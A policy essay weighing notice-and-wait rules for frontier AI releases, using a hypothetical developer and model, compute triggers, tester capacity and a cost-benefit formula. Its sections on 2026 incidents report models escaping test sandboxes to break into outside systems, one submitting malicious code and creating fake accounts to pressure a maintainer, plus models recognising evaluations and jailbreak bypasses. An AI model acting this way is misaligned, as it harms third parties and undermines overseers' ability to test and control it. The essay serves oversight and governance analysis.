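Suppose Alder starts training Heron on 1 November and finishes at the end of January. Its engineers use the model throughout February, and Alder wants to release it on 1 March.

In November, Alder can describe its data, computers, security and plans for testing. It can also forecast part of the result. Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model's error in predicting text falls fairly predictably as compute and data grow. That error correlates reasonably well with performance on many useful tasks, but models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted. Officials might learn that Heron should be clearly better than Alder's last model without learning whether it can break into a hospital's network.

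Haydn Belfield proposes notice before training in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but he accepts that people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A compulsory wait before training is therefore hard to justify for most training runs, because officials would have little to examine.

Security is an exception because thieves can copy a model as soon as it exists, so a weakness in Alder's defences needs fixing before then. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. An official who found Alder well below that level would have a good reason to object before the training run began.

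Notice without a wait is much easier to defend. It takes Alder a few hours and gives testers three months to reserve staff and hardware. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to do frontier runs, each once or twice a year, so there would be at most 20 notices a year.

### Why compute is a weakening trigger

A duty to give notice before training can't depend on test results, so it has to depend on compute or spending. Compute has become a less reliable guide as developers have learned to do more with it. Salvador estimated in *Certified Safe* (2024) that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving about as quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a quarter each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

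Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. This would keep the number of filings small, but the rule would no longer cover models as capable as those officials had thought worth examining two years earlier. That may be acceptable for hacking, if software companies have used the two years to fix the flaws such models can find. It is harder to accept for biological weapons, because society can't patch people's immune systems the way companies patch software.

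A count of training operations also misses the gains from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks officials would have to read that wording quite broadly to cover such gains.

Compute still works as an early trigger for the largest training runs. The law would need a second trigger, such as a test result or the developer's total spending, to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

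### What the 2026 containment failures imply

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that a model can do significant harm before it is released, so starting the clock only at release may be too late.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July. The fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found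 no other case as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in its own tests. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) found that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

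A wait before public release would not have prevented any of these incidents, or the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, because they all happened during testing. Starting the wait at internal deployment would not have prevented them by itself either, because officials would use that time to run tests, and the models got out during tests. A containment rule would have helped if it applied from the first day a model could use tools, whoever was running it. Such a rule could require testers to block internet access by default and watch the runs as they happen. AISI has since made both kinds of change.

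A separate argument supports starting the clock before ordinary internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in a section heading that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own. That is plausible, since an employee may give a model access to company code and training systems that no customer can reach. Internal use in February therefore matters more if the danger is that Heron will act against its developer's wishes, but release in March matters more if the danger is that criminals will misuse it, because they are unlikely to have access before then.

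However, a full 30-day wait before internal use would keep Alder from using its best model for research, including research on the model's safety. Anthropic already reviews its models before deploying them internally. A regulator could ask for a copy of such a review a few days before staff start using the model, and keep the power to object if the review showed a serious problem. Testing in a sealed environment would have to be exempt from the wait, because Alder needs it to produce the evidence for the review.

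Salvador suggests another way to learn about a model earlier, which is to estimate its capabilities at checkpoints (copies that a developer saves during training). Officials who saw a surprising result from a December checkpoint could prepare the right tests for February and would have less left to do in March.

### How long testers have had

Thirty days is a common figure in these rules and proposals, but it doesn't come from a study of how long it takes to test a model. Testing time has varied widely across recent releases. The US government first saw GPT-5.6 about six weeks before its public launch. Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's next model after Fable 5, got less outside scrutiny than Fable 5 had. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that only American organisations vetted it, and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the UK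 AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September.

AISI may have had to leave out some important tests of Astra. It had suspended its most dangerous hacking evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most evaluation activity only around 1 October. Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI classified as "critical", therefore reached the public while one of the world's best testing teams had stopped running its riskiest hacking tests.

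The suspension lasted about two months. If Britain had had a 30-day waiting period and treated silence as permission, a model filed in mid-August could have gone on sale in mid-September without those tests. A statute could pause the clock when the official tester can't work, but it would need to limit the pause. Otherwise, an accident in a government laboratory could keep every new model off the market.

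More time clearly helps with some tasks, such as looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. AISI's testers used to find one within minutes, but by late 2025 it took them several hours, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A month would have been ample time to find one, but a regulator that objected to every jailbreak would have blocked every model. The regulator would have to decide how easy a bypass must be, and how much harm it must allow, to justify a delay.

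Some problems take longer to appear than any of the proposed waits. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass only after the model's release, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. Such findings can change the assessment of a whole family of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents the company had recently disclosed.

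### Models that suspect a test

Extra days may also help little if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's December research, as reported by the Chinese news site ifeng. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

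A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving better as a result. Anthropic tried to distinguish the two by looking at Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The results would look too reassuring if the model were more careful during tests, and too alarming if it took risks because it thought nothing was real. The hacking incidents show that the second possibility is plausible.

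If Heron recognises AISI's test environment on the first day, it will probably recognise it on the sixtieth. Testers would need a different kind of access, such as the ability to examine the model's internal workings, or records of how it behaved when Alder's engineers gave it real work in February. The need for such records is one reason to extend the filing duty to internal use, even if the wait applies only to release. Experts disagree on how much tests of this kind can prove. One dispute in the 25 interviews for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* was whether scenarios built to elicit bad behaviour provide meaningful evidence.

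### Thirty or ninety days

The speed of AI progress gives a rough measure of what a wait costs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. For tasks that are mostly software work, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days:

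30 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.27 of a doubling

90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.82 of a doubling

The best public models can manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. Suppose Heron matches them on 1 March. On this trend, the best models would reach about 33 hours after a 30-day wait, leaving Heron slightly dated on release, and 48 hours after a 90-day wait, leaving it well behind.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would put a 30-day wait between 0.25 and 0.30 of a doubling. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend also measures usefulness at software work, which is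 related to danger but not the same thing.

If every developer has to wait 30 days, none falls behind the others. Each model arrives a month later, which mainly hurts customers, but progress continues at the same rate as long as developers keep training new models in the meantime. If a rival doesn't have to wait, the developers that do will lose ground to it, and then it matters a great deal whether the delay amounts to a quarter of a doubling or most of one.

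The same pace makes tests go out of date. A doubling every 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase in a year, so a test that was hard for the best models last December may be trivial for the best models this December. An office that spends all its time testing models will have none left to write new tests, and a longer waiting period would not fix that.

### What an approval rule does with silence

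*Certified Safe* would give silence the opposite meaning, because a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. In Salvador's scheme, a developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need authorisation, based on the model's details, a timetable, forecasts of its capabilities and checks on its security. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on requirements for release and plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its release and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

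The scheme copies the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Salvador says American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. However, aviation officials know fairly well what an aircraft must do to be safe. Salvador lists the lack of an equivalent for AI among the scheme's main challenges, since somebody would have to write a complete set of requirements and invent reliable experiments to test them. Unlike a wing, an AI model such as Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently when an inspector is watching.

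Whether silence should mean refusal or permission depends on how dangerous the model is and how much people lose by not having it.

### When a wait pays for itself

The trade-off can be put in a formula. Let *c* be the cost of each day's delay and *d* the number of days. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a grave flaw and *q* the chance that the review catches the flaw and gets it fixed. The wait is worth its cost if the harm it would avert, *H*, is large enough:

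H > (c × d) ÷ (p × q)

Suppose delaying Heron costs $20 million a day, counting both Alder's lost profits and its customers' losses. A 30-day wait then costs $600 million. If Heron has a 1% chance of a grave flaw and the review has a 50% chance of catching it, the wait averts the harm in one case out of 200:

H > $600 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $120 billion

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and at that rate $120 billion is equivalent to 12,000 deaths. A pandemic could easily exceed that, while most computer crime would not. The inputs are invented, so the table varies them one at a time, except in one row that combines a longer wait with a better chance of catching the flaw.

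| Change from the first example | Harm needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|
| None | $120 billion |
| Delay costs $5 million a day | $30 billion |
| Delay costs $100 million a day | $600 billion |
| Officials clear the model after 10 days | $40 billion |
| The wait lasts 90 days | $360 billion |
| The wait lasts 90 days and catches 80% of grave flaws | $225 billion |
| The chance of a grave flaw is 5% | $24 billion |
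| The chance of a grave flaw is 0.1% | $1.2 trillion |
| The review catches 90% of grave flaws | $67 billion |
| The review catches 10% of grave flaws | $600 billion |

The chance of a grave flaw is the hardest number to estimate, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold difference in that estimate alone would move the answer from $120 billion to $1.2 trillion. The calculation therefore can't settle whether a wait is worthwhile, but it shows which features of a rule matter.

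If testers can finish in ten days and the rule lets Alder go ahead at once, the harm needed to justify the wait falls by two thirds, with no loss of safety. Early clearance is the AI equivalent of early termination in merger review, and its availability should not depend on how the agency chooses to use its discretion in a given year.

The extra days in a longer wait need their own justification. Going from 30 to 90 days in the example costs another $1.2 billion and catches another 30% of grave flaws. Those 60 days are worthwhile only if the harm exceeds $400 billion, although the threshold for the 90 days as a whole is $225 billion. If the extra time goes on tests that the model recognises, the improvement could be close to zero.

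The formula also gives a reason to treat downloadable weights differently. If Alder serves Heron through an interface, an early discovery averts only the harm that would have happened before Alder switched the model off. Once the weights are released, people can keep using their copies, so an early discovery averts all the harm they would have done with them. A wait of 30 days or longer is therefore easier to justify for weights.

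### An unexamined model on day 30

If the wait ends and nobody has tested Heron, the review had no chance of catching a flaw, so the delay cost $600 million and prevented no harm. A notice-and-wait rule with too few testers can therefore be worse than no wait, leaving aside any benefit to people outside the government who use the time to repair their own systems.

Suppose the testers could finish if the regulator had another 20 days. The cost of the first 30 days can't be recovered, so only the extension's $400 million cost matters. With the same probabilities as before, the extension is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $80 billion. A legislature that accepted the original wait because it thought the harm exceeded $120 billion should therefore want the extension too.

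The weakness of this argument is that it would also justify another 20 days on day 50 if the testers needed them, so the law should allow only one extension, of fixed length. The law could also require the regulator to certify that testing has begun, so that it couldn't use the extension merely to put off starting.

For models released through an interface, treating silence after one extension as permission seems a reasonable default, provided officials can still act later. The case for requiring approval is stronger when developers release weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone. But a developer could challenge a ban with no deadline as a restraint on speech, and the rule would fall hardest on small companies that publish their models openly. A longer fixed wait, after which the regulator would have to go to court to block the release, would be easier to defend, though a few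 dangerous models might get through.

Developers sometimes delay their own releases. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before releasing it because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Later in September, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). A leading company can evidently survive a delay of several weeks, but it may be less willing to wait when an outsider makes the decision.

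### Staff and confidentiality

All of this depends on having people who can test the models. METR, one of the most experienced groups, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish measurements some time after a release, or skip a model, because its capacity is limited. At this spring's rate of two new models a month, a team that needed a month for each would have to double in size to keep up, and would still have nobody spare to cover illness, new tests or an accident like AISI's.

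Agreeing on the work earlier would solve part of the problem. A notice-and-wait rule could use the list of requirements and experiments from Salvador's scheme without making release depend on approval. Alder and the regulator would settle the list during training, Alder would run most of the experiments in February, and officials would spend March checking the results and trying their own attacks.

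Testers also need to see things that the public can't. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Official testers should have at least the same right.

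Secrecy can also hurt the developer. Under the 2026 executive order, the record behind a decision that a model is covered is classified. The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) concludes that this leaves the developer little ability to challenge the decision. A compulsory rule would need to let the developer's security-cleared lawyers or technical staff see the evidence.

If a regulator's silence counts as permission, outsiders also can't tell whether it examined a model and found no problems or never examined it at all. The antitrust agencies publish yearly counts of filings, investigations and challenges. An AI regulator could publish similar counts, along with the number of models whose waiting period expired without a test. That number would reveal no trade secrets, and Congress could use it to judge whether the regulator needed more staff.

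### Foreign and open-weight developers

The U.S. government can enforce a waiting period against a foreign company that wants to sell to Americans. If the company served its model from its own computers, the government could fine its American business or block its customers' payments. Enforcement is much harder against a company that posts its model's weights on a foreign website, because Americans can download them whether or not the company does business in the United States.

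Under Belfield's proposal, a company could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run only if it accepted oversight, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import them. To detect secret runs, inspectors could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to solve it in time, and the inspector would learn nothing else about what the chip was doing. Belfield admits that these ideas would be much less attractive if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same results from far less compute. They also would not address models that already exist or countries that can make their own chips.

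The value of reviewing an American model also depends on what foreign models can do. A review prevents only the harm that people couldn't do with another model. Anthropic's tests suggest that this was very little for Fable 5. Heron might be different if it were well ahead of anything that people could download. If foreign developers would publish an equally capable model six months later, a 30-day wait could be most valuable as a head start for the companies that maintain widely used software. They would get Heron in March, before the public, and have until September to fix the flaws they found with it.
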